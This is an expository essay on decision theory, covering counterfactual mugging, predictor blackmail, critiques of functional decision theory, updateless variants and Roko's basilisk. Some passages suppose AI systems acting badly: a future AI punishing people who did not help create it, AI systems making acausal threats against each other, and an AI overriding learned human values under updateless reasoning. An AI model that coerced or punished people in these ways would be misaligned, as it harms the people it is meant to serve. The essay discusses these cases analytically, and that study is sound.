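Suppose that an agent will come across the genuine game with probability g. If it is the kind of agent that pays, a liar will also approach it with probability f and tell the same story. Refusing is worth nothing either way. The paying policy is worth g × (5,000 − 0.5x) − fx, so it is worthwhile only if

g × (5,000 − 0.5x) > fx.

For x = 100, f must be less than 49.5 times g. For x = 5,000, f must be less than half of g.

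| Demand | Average gain from a genuine game | Liars per genuine game at break-even | Share of demands that are genuine at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $4,950 | 49.5 | 1% |
| $1,000 | $4,500 | 4.5 | 10% |
| $5,000 | $2,500 | 0.5 | 50% |
| $9,000 | $500 | 0.06 | 90% |

The last column takes into account that a genuine game leads to a demand only half the time, while a liar always makes one. It simplifies to x/10,000, the sum demanded divided by the prize, so the agent should pay if the chance that the demand is genuine is greater than this.

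At $100 this looks generous, but f depends on the agent's own policy, because an agent known to hand over $5,000 on hearing a story about a coin will attract many liars. And g is probably tiny, since it requires someone willing to lose thousands of dollars a game. Under these conditions a UDT agent refuses to pay. It is still following the policy that looked best beforehand, which now takes liars into account.

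Genuine games do leave some evidence. If most people would pay, there should be roughly one person who received $10,000 without asking for every person asked for $100. An agent could decide to pay only if it can find some of these winners. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has argued that most people say they would pay once they imagine the predictor as a regular part of the environment. One possible reason, based on the inequality, is that f is then small compared with g.

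A liar can also make the demand look better by naming a bigger prize. If he says that heads would have brought $10 million, the share of genuine demands needed to justify paying $100 falls from 1% to 0.001%, and he can make the larger claim just as easily. Pascal's mugger, discussed in a later section, relies on this.

Nesov's readers raised two other doubts about the story. One imagined a rival predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the first one. If the agent meets the rival with probability p and the original otherwise, paying is still the better policy as long as 4,950 × (1 − p) is more than 10,000 × p, or p is below about 33%. The agent has been told about the first predictor and has no particular reason to believe in the second. Another reader changed the demand, so that the predictor asks for 15 murders in return for what she would have done on heads. Someone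 replied that an agent who heard this should think it more likely that it had gone insane. The probability of insanity then replaces the probability of a liar in the inequality, and the harm from being wrong is enormous.

### The charge of circularity

Suppose again that the agent knows the story is true. Chris Leong, who has written several essays on the problem, thinks the agent should pay but considers the usual argument for paying circular. According to that argument, an agent should take the heads case into account because agents that do so are better off on average. But the average includes the $10,000 from heads, and the dispute is about whether a result that didn't happen should count. Someone who refuses can accept that refusing would have lost them the $10,000 on heads, but reply that this is irrelevant because the coin landed tails.

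Saying that the agent would have committed itself to paying doesn't obviously help. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that acts as if it had committed to taking one box will probably find a million dollars in it, but here the agent that acts as if it had made no commitment keeps its $100. Leong makes the difficulty more vivid by supposing that the predictor wants the agent's hand, in return for saving its life if the coin had landed the other way.

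A defender of paying replied to Leong that we are calculating the average now, while we decide how to reason and before any coin has landed, and that paying is the better policy from this position. Judging only from the tails case assumes that agents should update, which is also in dispute. Leong accepts this for demands that an agent might face in future, which leaves open the case of an agent that meets the demand without ever having thought about such games. The defender conceded that such an agent could refuse a few times without being clearly irrational, because it is still learning how to decide, as long as it doesn't keep refusing forever.

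*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent card game that doesn't involve a strange offer. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob, who can predict her policy, states his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it reduces her loss from 25 cents to nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she has one. Showing low cards costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing any card costs her 25. The better policy therefore requires Alice to give up 25 cents when her card is low, to reduce what she would have lost if it had been high. Good poker players do this all the time, although they also have future hands to consider.

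Leong's own answer is the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which cousin_it, another LessWrong contributor, devised independently. The predictor now asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. She then pays $10,000 if she predicted that the agent would have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 either way. An agent that ignores the result that didn't happen refuses either way and gets nothing. So Leong can argue against ignoring the other result without averaging over the two results.

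It's less clear that this supports paying in the original problem. In the discussion of Leong's *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (2020), one reader pointed out that an EDT agent can also get $9,900 if it believes that what it does on heads is good evidence of what it would do on tails. Such an agent pays for its own benefit in this world, so it doesn't need to care about one in which the coin landed differently. Leong has suggested asking for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, so that an agent could reasonably decide the two cases differently. An agent that always pays would still gain $9,900 or $9,800. But the reader's main point still holds. An agent can pay here because a policy of paying is better in every case, and refuse in counterfactual mugging because there it isn't. LessWrong's entry draws the same distinction between updateless choices that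 help the agent in its present situation and those that benefit only its other possible selves.

In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leong makes the stakes more lopsided. The predictor asks for $1, and does $1 million of damage if she has predicted that the agent would have refused on the other result. One sceptic objected that any punishment would have to come through a version of himself that doesn't exist. Another reader replied that the prediction does exist, and that the sceptic had just told everyone what it would be. Another complaint was that Leong had turned a bribe into extortion, and that readiness to pay attracts more of both. Leong responded by stipulating that nobody will ever find out and that nothing can deter the predictor. This makes paying look much better, because a policy of refusing is useful only against people who would leave you alone if they expected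 you to refuse.

### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Nesov published another version of the problem six months after the first. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, the predictor looks up the 10,000th decimal digit of pi instead of tossing a coin. The digit is 8, an even number, so she asks for $100. If it had been odd, she would have paid the agent $10,000, provided the agent would give her $100 on learning that the digit was even. An agent that can't calculate the digit in its head may give even and odd equal chances beforehand, so the figures are the same as for the coin. But the digit could never have been odd, whereas the coin could have landed heads, at least in the ordinary sense.

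This raises the question of what the predictor is predicting. Suppose she uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5, and has to work out what the agent would do if it were even. Nesov suggests that she find the part of the agent's program that calculates whether the digit is odd, replace its answer with "no", and run the rest. One objection was that there is no single correct way to do this, just as there is no obvious way to edit somebody's mind so that the number 1 is even. If different predictors would edit the program differently, the agent's reward depends on details of the predictor as well as on how the agent decides.

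Leong avoids the operation by having the predictor ask only what the agent would do if it received the message that the digit is even. This question has an answer because a program has some response to any message, even a false one. But it may have no good answer for an agent that checks the digit for itself, since such an agent would realise that the message was wrong, as a participant in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* noted. Another proposal in that discussion was to start from the false assumption that the digit is even, compare the proofs that the agent pays and that it refuses, and believe the conclusion with the shorter proof. This could penalise an agent merely because the digit is very easy to calculate.

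An agent that keeps paying will eventually find the digit obvious. The original post in that discussion compares this to a demand for money on the grounds that 2 + 2 = 4. Some participants thought the agent should still pay if it could verify that the predictor had chosen the question without favouring either answer. How the question was chosen also matters for detecting fraud. A demander who uses a coin has to lie about the toss or the prize to cheat, but one who uses pi can find an even digit first and then describe it truthfully. He still counts as a liar in the inequality above, because he would never have offered a game he could lose.

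### How much to leave un-updated

The researcher Martín Soto thinks these puzzles reveal a general trade-off. An agent that may have to play the pi game has a reason not to let its payment depend on the digit, because an agent that would refuse to pay on learning that the digit was even gives up an expected $4,950. But mathematical facts are useful for many other purposes, so an agent has to decide for each fact whether to let its later actions depend on it. Using the fact can help the agent respond better to its situation, but other agents may be able to exploit how it responds. Soto argues that no rule can settle this for every agent, because the answer depends on what the agent believed at the start. Those beliefs may be poor if the agent stopped revising them early.

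Yudkowsky replied that this isn't what being updateless means. An updateless agent has no reason to avoid information. It learns whatever it likes, and reacts in the way its past self would have wanted. It might use the fact that the coin landed tails to settle a bet with a friend, and still hand over the $100. In Yudkowsky's view, a rational agent should never be worse off for learning something unless another agent deliberately punishes it for learning.

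Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and said the trade-off was about which actions should depend on what they learn. I think the reply refutes the idea that these agents avoid information out of fear, but it doesn't resolve how to choose their starting beliefs.

Another participant suggested a compromise where an agent updates on its own calculations but not on what it observes. Such an agent would pay when the demand depends on a coin toss and refuse when it depends on pi. Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between the two kinds of information.

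Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, extends the case to repeated demands in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). A week after the agent pays its first $100, the predictor comes back and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. She will return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, she would have brought the agent $10,000 every week instead. After 100 weeks the agent has paid $10,000. A UDT agent that can afford the payments never stops paying, because each one looks as good from before the toss as the first did.

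Demski's other example is an agent that initially saw a 50% chance that it lived among lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to refuse such demands. If the rewards are large enough, a UDT agent on Earth will refuse the predictor because of them, even after it is obvious that there are no lizards. Demski considers a rule under which an agent eventually updates on each fact. The agent would eventually disregard the lizards, but it would also stop paying for the old coin toss at some point. The objection is that an agent following this rule would want to replace it with a fully updateless one. Demski answered that nobody had proved that UDT agents would want to keep their own rule either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched some basic results on when expected-utility maximisers, including several kinds of updateless agent, would keep their way of deciding.

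"Open-minded" comes from a 2023 proposal to let an updateless agent revise its starting beliefs in certain circumstances. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, says the aim is to allow some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. One of the proposal's originators gave two grounds for revision: becoming aware of a new possibility, and thinking further about how to choose starting beliefs. Hearing that a coin landed tails is neither of these, so an open-minded agent would still pay the $100. But if the agent had never considered that people might invent coin tosses to get money, becoming aware of that possibility could change its policy. Ordinary UDT has trouble with such discoveries because, as *Embedded Agency* points out, it makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation.

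Demski made a more definite proposal in *Geometric UDT* (2025), with the example of an AI system that has to find out whether humans value puppies or rainbows. The system gives each hypothesis a 50% chance. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If only the actual world matters, the system should find out which they value and make that, for an average of 95. But suppose each hypothesis also gives full value to what the system would have made in the other case. Making rainbows in both cases is then worth 200 if humans value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies. That averages 100, still more than the 95 from making what humans value in each case. A UDT system would therefore fill the world with rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies.

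Demski would have the hypotheses bargain instead. Each is guaranteed at least what it would get if the system updated in the ordinary way, and the system chooses the policy that maximises the product of their gains above that level. It can't choose rainbows everywhere, because that would leave the puppy hypothesis with 0 instead of its guaranteed 90. A reader objected that if both hypotheses really care equally about both cases, rainbows are the more efficient way to produce value. Demski answered that the 50–50 split represents ignorance about what humans truly value, and that they would not want to risk losing all of it. A technical weakness of the method is that two exactly opposed hypotheses are enough to block its search for improvements.

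Suppose we apply this method to the predictor's demand, with heads and tails as the two hypotheses. Paying would put the payoff under heads $10,000 above its guarantee and the payoff under tails $100 below its guarantee, so the agent refuses. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, paying yields a net $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, so the agent pays. Someone who accepts a cost only as part of a policy that also benefits them in the actual outcome would make the same choices. But these choices depend on how we divide up the hypotheses. If a single hypothesis covers both results of the toss, paying raises its average payoff by $4,950, so the agent pays the predictor.

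## Blackmail by someone who predicts the victim's answer

In counterfactual mugging, the predictor rewards agents that would pay. A blackmailer who can predict her victims' answers targets such agents instead. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case called mechanical blackmail, based on an earlier example by Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that would publish it online, which would cost each of them the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once she starts the program, only the victim can stop it, by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. The program automatically sends him a letter explaining this. The blackmailer doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that he will pay, and her predictions are always right.

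If the default is that no letter arrives, this case meets Armstrong's conditions for extortion. The shopkeeper might have doubted that the racketeer would carry out his threat, but this victim can't doubt the blackmailer's, because she has given up the choice of whether to carry out hers. This also means that she will be ruined along with him if he refuses.

A CDT agent that receives the letter pays, because the program is already running and paying costs $1,000 while refusing costs $1,000,000. An EDT agent pays too. It already knows from the letter that the blackmailer expects payment, so its choice is evidence only about whether the secret will come out. The blackmailer foresees that both agents will pay, so she sends both a letter. Before the letter arrived, either agent would have paid for a way to commit to refusing.

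An FDT agent compares the two answers its decision procedure could give on reading such a letter. If the answer were "pay", the blackmailer would have predicted it and started the program, and the agent would lose $1,000. If the answer were "refuse", she would have predicted that and left the agent alone. So the agent refuses. A UDT agent also refuses, because it compares policies before any letter arrives, and a policy of paying is worth −$1,000 while a policy of refusing is worth $0. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an FDT agent that has received a letter would not want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay. A decision procedure that allowed such exceptions would attract blackmailers.

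### Commitments that come too late

Soares and Fallenstein used their version to argue that agents should choose policies. In it, an AI system has made a fortune on the stock market, and a researcher has obtained its source code. He can release a computer virus that will crash the market, costing each of them at least $150 million, unless the system wires him $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay.

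Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, since $100 million is less than $150 million. But CDT also recommends that anyone designing a system for a world with such researchers build one that refuses. The designer and the system have the same goal and the same information about the researcher, yet CDT gives them opposite advice. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the system should choose a policy, as the designer would. A version of CDT that evaluated policies in this way would recommend refusing to pay.

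That version still fails in a variant called retro blackmail. The researcher steals the system's original code. The system then gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it will never pay. Afterwards, the researcher decides whether to release the virus. He knows about the chance to rewrite, so he has to predict from the old code whether the system will take it. According to CDT, nothing the system does now can affect a prediction based on an earlier copy. If the researcher will expect payment anyway, the rewrite would only raise the loss from $100 million to $150 million. A CDT system that was sure of this would pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. A UDT system rewrites itself, because it treats the old copy as running the same procedure and reaching the same conclusion.

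A human equivalent would be a blackmailer who has read only the victim's teenage diaries. The victim may since have sworn never to pay blackmail, but the oath protects him only if she could tell from the diaries that he would later swear it. Commitment is therefore an incomplete remedy for a CDT agent, which sees a reason to commit only if the blackmailer hasn't yet made her forecast or will see the commitment.

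### When the blackmailer makes mistakes

Nobody predicts perfectly, so an agent that refuses to pay will sometimes receive a letter. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the blackmailer has a 0.0009 probability of wrongly predicting that a refuser will pay. A policy of refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses even after a letter arrives, when it knows that the blackmailer has mispredicted and that it will lose the full $1,000,000.

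They also write that the agent would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%. At that rate a refuser would lose only $110 on average, so the figure is presumably a misprint for 0.11%, which gives an average loss of $1,100.

These figures assume that everyone who would pay gets a letter. If the blackmailer is wrong with the same probability e about payers and refusers, the average costs are

refusing: e × $1,000,000

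paying: (1 − e) × $1,000.

Refusing is the better policy if 1,000e < 1 − e, which means that e must be below 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%.

Let c be the probability that a person the blackmailer has selected will pay. She gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $1,000,000 if he doesn't, so starting the program is profitable only if c × 1,000 > (1 − c) × 1,000,000. That requires c to be above 1,000/1,001, or just over 99.9%.

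A blackmailer can be careful enough to make a profit without being accurate enough for refusal to be the better policy, because her confidence depends on how common refusers are as well as on her skill. Suppose a share r of her potential victims would refuse. Among the people she expects to pay, the ratio of payers to refusers is (1 − r)(1 − e) to r × e, and she needs this to be more than 1,000 to 1.

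| Share of people who would refuse | Highest error rate at which she breaks even | Refuser's average loss at that rate | Payer's average loss at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | almost 50% | $500,000 | $500 |
| 1% | 9.0% | $90,000 | $910 |
| 10% | 0.89% | $8,900 | $990 |
| 50% | 0.10% | $999 | $999 |
| 90% | 0.011% | $111 | $1,000 |

If almost everyone pays, the blackmailer needs hardly any skill at prediction, and a lone refuser seriously risks being mistaken for a payer. If more than half of people refuse, she can make money only if she predicts so accurately that each person does better by refusing. A CDT agent takes the share of refusers as given, while an FDT agent also has to consider how many other people decide as it does, because they will give the same answer. If there are enough of them, their refusals could make her blackmail unprofitable.

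Ordinary blackmailers usually ask for more than a thousandth of the damage they threaten, and many risk less than their victims do. If the demand is x, and exposure would cost the victim V and the blackmailer L, then refusing is the better policy when e is below x/(x + V). The blackmailer expects to gain only if the chance of payment is above L/(L + x). The next table keeps V at $1,000,000.

| Demand | Refusing is better if her error rate is below | Confidence she needs if she risks $1,000,000 | Confidence she needs if she risks $10,000 |
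|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 91% |
| $10,000 | 1% | 99% | 50% |
| $100,000 | 9% | 91% | 9% |
| $500,000 | 33% | 67% | 2% |

A blackmailer who risks $10,000 and asks for $10,000 breaks even if only half her victims pay. She may well be wrong about refusers more than 1% of the time, and then refusing costs more than paying. Refusal is hardest to justify when a careless blackmailer asks for very little, and becomes easier to justify as the demand grows or she knows her victims better. But a blackmailer who understands this has no reason to keep asking for very little. At an error rate of 1%, she could ask for about $10,100 before refusing became the better policy.

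Ordinary blackmailers also don't have a machine that forces them to carry out their threats. When a victim refuses, the blackmailer has to decide whether to publish, which would incriminate her and gain her nothing. If she would publish only one time in ten, a refusal costs a tenth as much on average, and refusing a $1,000 demand is better as long as her error rate is below about 1% instead of 0.1%. These thresholds assume that she threatens only people she expects to pay. If she threatens everybody, her victims don't have this reason to refuse.

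### Paying $1 to avoid ruin

Wolfgang Schwarz wrote *On Functional Decision Theory* after refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. In his main example, a blackmailer threatens to reveal an indiscretion that would ruin the victim, who can prevent this with a single payment of $1. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. Functional decision theory (FDT) tells the victim to refuse because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz objects that this is irrelevant to someone who is already being blackmailed.

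He adds two conditions that rule out easy answers. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so someone who follows FDT can still receive the letter. The victim is also certain that he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone in future.

In 2022 a commenter objected that an FDT agent does pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough, and that the theory determines how small. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the formula above implies that an FDT agent pays a $1 demand unless the blackmailer's error rate is below 1 in 1,000,001. Schwarz agreed that the answer depends on the error rate but replied, correctly, that there is still some rate at which an FDT agent prefers ruin to losing a dollar. The agent would find itself in that position less than once in a million times, but Schwarz holds that the rarity of a disaster is no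 reason to choose it once it can be avoided for $1.

Another reply, from a LessWrong contributor whom a reader quoted to Schwarz, is that the victim shouldn't assume he is real. The blackmailer has to consider what the victim would do on receiving the letter, and he may be only the hypothetical victim in her reasoning. If he refuses, he is almost certainly hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

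The reply is easier to accept if the blackmailer forecasts by running a conscious copy of the victim. In counterfactual mugging, a CDT agent that might be such a copy had a causal reason to pay, but here the same uncertainty doesn't settle whether to pay. Suppose a CDT agent facing a $1,000 demand thinks it is equally likely to be the copy or the original, and expects the original to pay. If it is the copy, refusing saves the original $1,000. If it is the original, refusing costs $999,000 more than paying. The larger possible loss leads it to pay. Now suppose it expects the original to refuse. A perfect predictor never sends a letter to a refuser, so an agent reading one must be the copy. Paying would cause the original to lose $1,000,000, so it refuses. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, and this reasoning doesn't guarantee that the agent will start with the better one. *Can CDT rationalise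 the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines more generally whether changing an agent's beliefs about its own location can lead CDT to the policy that was best beforehand.

The philosopher William MacAskill turns an intuition like Schwarz's into a general principle in *A critique of functional decision theory* (2019). He argues that FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a basic constraint that an agent who knows for certain what each act will bring should choose the one with the best result. In his example, an agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb, in plain view, that will burn the agent to death. A predictor put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right-hand box, and would have left the box empty otherwise. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. FDT recommends taking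 the left-hand box, despite the visible bomb.

Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, defends taking the left-hand box. An agent with this policy saves $100 almost every time and dies with a probability of one in a trillion trillion, so the policy is bad only if the agent values its life at more than $100 trillion trillion. Heighn's opponent, the blogger omnizoid, had proposed a blackmailer who mistakenly picks someone who won't pay only once in a googol (10^100) times. Heighn gives the same kind of answer to this case. The more extreme numbers don't bring the two sides closer, because a lower error rate makes the policy look better beforehand but doesn't help the agent who has to take the bomb. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its case about the $1 payment from premises the other accepts.

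### Which agent does better

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly on the grounds that FDT agents lose less to blackmailers. Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents we count. Suppose a blackmailer who demands $1,000, and whose predictions are wrong 0.05% of the time, considers a million FDT agents and a million CDT agents. About 500 FDT agents get letters and lose $1,000,000 each by refusing, or $500 million in total. About 999,500 CDT agents get letters and lose $1,000 each by paying, or just under $1 billion in total. As a group, the FDT agents lose about half as much. But among agents who get a letter, each FDT agent loses a thousand times as much as each CDT agent.

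Schwarz accepts that it can make sense to count the letters that never arrive, at least when the agent's own dispositions are the reason they don't. An engineer who wanted to build an agent that prospers over its lifetime would count them. But Schwarz doesn't think this is the right test of a rational choice, and he points out that even the engineer might avoid FDT if somebody were punishing agents for using it.

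Yudkowsky and Soares had already granted that no theory does best in every problem, since someone could always punish its users. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how it behaves in the dilemma at hand. Mechanical blackmail counts as fair, because the blackmailer cares only whether the victim would pay. But they have no formal definition of fairness, and they describe one of the obstacles to giving one. Someone could keep a copy of an FDT agent and punish anyone who acts as the copy does. Other agents could avoid the punishment by acting differently, but the FDT agent could not, even though the punishment is for an action rather than a theory.

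Schwarz thinks the trouble is the word "depends". If it refers to evidence, EDT will often win. If it refers to what the agent can bring about, a causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading under which FDT would usually win, but suspects it is tailored to FDT.

In the discussion of Heighn's earlier response to Schwarz, *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"*, a reader quoted the researcher Caspar Oesterheld, who has argued that finding an agreed measure for comparing decision theories is probably as hard as finding the right theory. Heighn disagreed, saying that the utilities stated in each problem provide the measure. But the disagreement in the example above is over whether to average the undisputed utilities across everyone the blackmailer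 considers or only across those she writes to.

Schwarz also describes a case in which he thinks FDT agents do worse by any measure. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, whereas a CDT agent in his place would have none and live happily.

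Heighn objects that the two agents face different problems because only the FDT agent shares a theory with his father. If each agent's father had followed the same theory as his son, the CDT agent would never have been born. A commenter on Schwarz's essay objected that the father had no reason to accept a miserable life unless his own existence depended on the same choice, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz replied that he had said only that the son has reason to believe his father faced the same choice, not that the father really did. The example also shows that FDT can count benefits that have nothing to do with the agent's own reputation. A blackmailer responds to what this particular victim would do, whereas the father was never predicting his son. An engineer who wants agents to resist blackmail needs them to consider how others respond to predictions of their behavior,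 but may have no use for agents that also consider what others did by following the same theory.

### Supposing that a function gives a different answer

An FDT agent that refuses has to imagine its procedure returning "pay" instead, which means supposing that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have. Schwarz knows of no good account of how to do this. Mathematicians make false suppositions, such as that there is a largest prime number, but they use them to derive contradictions, and anything follows from a contradiction. By that reasoning, if FDT had recommended paying, it would be true both that the blackmailer would have sent a letter and that she would not have sent one.

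Supposing the falsehood may also make the agent's beliefs break the rules of probability, which require it to be certain of whatever follows from its certainties. The agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, but arithmetic may imply that the supposition is false. It is also unclear what else should change when the agent supposes that FDT gives a different answer about blackmail. If FDT's answer to Newcomb's problem changes too, an agent might refuse to pay a blackmailer because of the money it would make from opaque boxes.

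Schwarz adds that FDT can't simply be a different view of what would happen if the agent refused. In the scenario that makes refusal attractive, no letter comes, so the agent has nothing to refuse. FDT therefore evaluates the act of refusing by a situation in which the agent doesn't perform it. Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares don't use a more ordinary supposition, such as "I am the kind of agent who refuses", since such agents could exist whatever the mathematical facts about FDT.

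The philosopher Alexander Kocurek, who favours CDT, has since defended FDT with a similar idea. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, he points out that "the agent's decision procedure" can mean whichever procedure the agent happens to have. On this reading, a victim who supposes that his procedure returned "pay" is supposing that he had a different procedure, which is possible. This works for humans, who rarely know which function describes their decisions. The difficulty returns for an agent that is certain of its own procedure, such as a program that can read its source code, and FDT was designed with such agents in mind.

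For them, Kocurek suggests treating the false supposition as a change in what the agent's symbols mean. The theorist's word "not" keeps its usual meaning while the agent's may shift, so the agent's probabilities can still obey the standard rules when the theorist states them. This answers the worry about coherence, but the agent still has to choose among a vast number of reinterpretations. As Kocurek notes, Levinstein and Soares (2020) also acknowledge in their defence of FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, that the theory needs a better account of such suppositions.

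The missing account matters little in mechanical blackmail, because the problem specifies how likely a letter is for agents that pay and for agents that refuse. It matters more with real blackmailers, whose methods are unknown. Suppose a blackmailer writes to every dentist in town because dentists usually pay. A dentist who follows FDT has to decide whether her forecast depends on his decision procedure or only on his profession. If it depends only on his profession, refusing would not have prevented the letter, and he should pay. If she formed her forecast by watching many people who reason as he does, his procedure may have influenced it, but FDT doesn't yet supply a rule for deciding how much.

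### A victim who is too proud to pay

Schwarz thinks that agents who follow CDT can resist blackmail if they care about something other than money, so they don't need FDT. In his story, Stormy threatens to reveal Donald's indiscretion, which would also expose her as a blackmailer. If Donald is so proud that he would rather bring them both down than submit, refusing is his best act even after she has made the threat, and if she knows this, she won't threaten him.

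Pride makes the victim of mechanical blackmail refuse only if it is strong. Suppose the humiliation of paying is worth P dollars to him. Paying then costs him $1,000 + P and refusing costs $1,000,000, so he refuses only if P is more than $999,000. Schwarz says if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. To anyone who thinks evolution should have favoured FDT, he replies that evolution could have produced pride and concern for others instead.

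Heighn complains that this changes the problem instead of solving it, as if the chess computer Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov by redefining the opening position as a win. A commenter on Schwarz's essay objected that it blurs the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategy for reaching them, and so removes the standard for judging strategies. These are fair objections if the question is what a purely selfish victim should do. Schwarz thinks such a victim should pay. He brings in pride to explain how agents can be protected from blackmail without a new theory of rational choice, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that their goals have changed.

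Pride is less flexible than FDT, though. A victim whose pride is worth $999,001 refuses to pay $1,000 however often the blackmailer makes mistakes. At an error rate of 1%, his policy costs him $10,000 on average, not counting his feelings, whereas paying would cost $990. An FDT agent would pay. But a proud victim doesn't have to work out what the blackmailer's forecast depends on, the step that FDT leaves unclear. A designer who makes a system proud from the start also protects it against the researcher who steals its original code.

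### Threats that nobody sends

In July 2010 a LessWrong contributor called Roko suggested that a future AI, otherwise benevolent, might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped create it. Punishing them could not change the past, but people who foresaw the punishment might start helping, so the AI might have a reason to be the kind that punishes. Decision theorists call this acausal extortion, since the two sides never communicate and each can only reason about the other. The idea is known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills people who meet its gaze, because only those who have heard of the threat are supposed to be in danger. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it on the site for five years.

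The essay *Worrying less about acausal extortion* reproduces Yudkowsky's 2014 explanation of why he thinks the threat fails. By the time the AI exists, people have either helped or not, and punishing them uses resources for no gain. An AI that followed CDT would therefore not punish anyone. Yudkowsky doesn't regard this as decisive, because other decision theories allow an agent to act on a policy even when it is too late to influence anyone.

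Suppose the AI chooses a policy of punishing people who don't help it. Punishing someone would use resources worth C to the AI, that person's help would be worth B, and the policy would raise the chance of getting the help by d. The policy can be worthwhile only if d × B is greater than C times the chance that the person doesn't help. So d must be more than zero, which is very hard to arrange, because the person in the past would have to predict the AI well enough to believe in the punishment if it were really going to happen and disbelieve in it otherwise. Someone who vaguely imagines a vengeful AI will imagine the same thing whatever the real one does, so the AI would do best to let people believe in the punishment without carrying it out. Yudkowsky's view is that nobody on Earth knows enough to make themselves a target for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried.

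One reader of the essay asked why the AI wouldn't punish people anyway, if doing so made cooperation even slightly more likely. Fear of punishment could make some people more likely to help. But they fear an AI they have imagined, and the real one can't increase that fear by carrying out the threat later.

A refusal policy makes d zero even if the person could predict the AI perfectly. An AI that knew he would never help in response to a threat would gain nothing from a policy of punishing him, just as the blackmailer has no reason to start her program against a victim who won't pay. People associate the basilisk with FDT and UDT because these theories allow an agent to respond to a threat that nobody has sent, but the theories also explain why the agent should be known to ignore it. One can also just as easily imagine a rival AI that punishes everyone who helped the first one, like the rival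 predictor in counterfactual mugging.

The essay was written for people distressed by the idea, and its author thinks that going through every possible exception usually prolongs their anxiety. Another participant agreed that such extortion probably doesn't work between humans and AIs, but worried that once advanced AI exists, two AI systems might be able to examine each other's decision procedures closely enough to make uncommunicated threats believable. Human ignorance would then no longer provide protection, and to avoid such threats, an AI would have to rely on being predictably unwilling to give in.

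## A letter that ties payment to a possible termite infestation

A demand can succeed even if the person making it is unable to do any harm. The main case that Levinstein and Soares bring against evidential decision theory (EDT) is XOR blackmail, whose name comes from "exclusive or", the logical operation that requires exactly one of two statements to be true. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. He also forecasts what she would do if she received a letter from him asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these holds:

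- the house is sound, and she will pay when she reads the letter
- the house has termites, and she will not pay when she reads the letter.

The letter explains all this without telling her which of the two is true. His forecasts are always right. Should she pay?

The predictor isn't threatening her. He didn't put termites in the house, and he won't do anything to her if she refuses. In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the usual name because a letter like this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The letter doesn't fit Armstrong's model of extortion either, because there is no threat to carry out. But it is in the same class as extortion under the rival test, which is whether you are better off when others expect you to refuse.

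### How the letter misleads

An EDT agent considers what each act would reveal about the house. Among those who read the letter, everyone who pays has a sound house and loses only $1,000, while everyone who refuses has termites and loses $1,000,000, so the EDT agent pays.

A CDT agent reasons that the termites are either there or not. Whatever their probability, paying makes it $1,000 poorer, so it refuses. (In mechanical blackmail it pays, because refusing there would cause the loss.)

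An FDT agent also refuses, but for a different reason. It thinks its answer affects whether the letter comes, but not whether there are termites. To illustrate the difference, Yudkowsky and Soares ask agents who refused and do have termites what would have happened if they had paid. The CDT agent says it would still have received the letter and would have lost $1,001,000, which would mean the infallible predictor had made a mistake. The FDT agent says the letter would never have come.

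A UDT agent compares the two policies before any letter arrives. Let p be the probability of termites.

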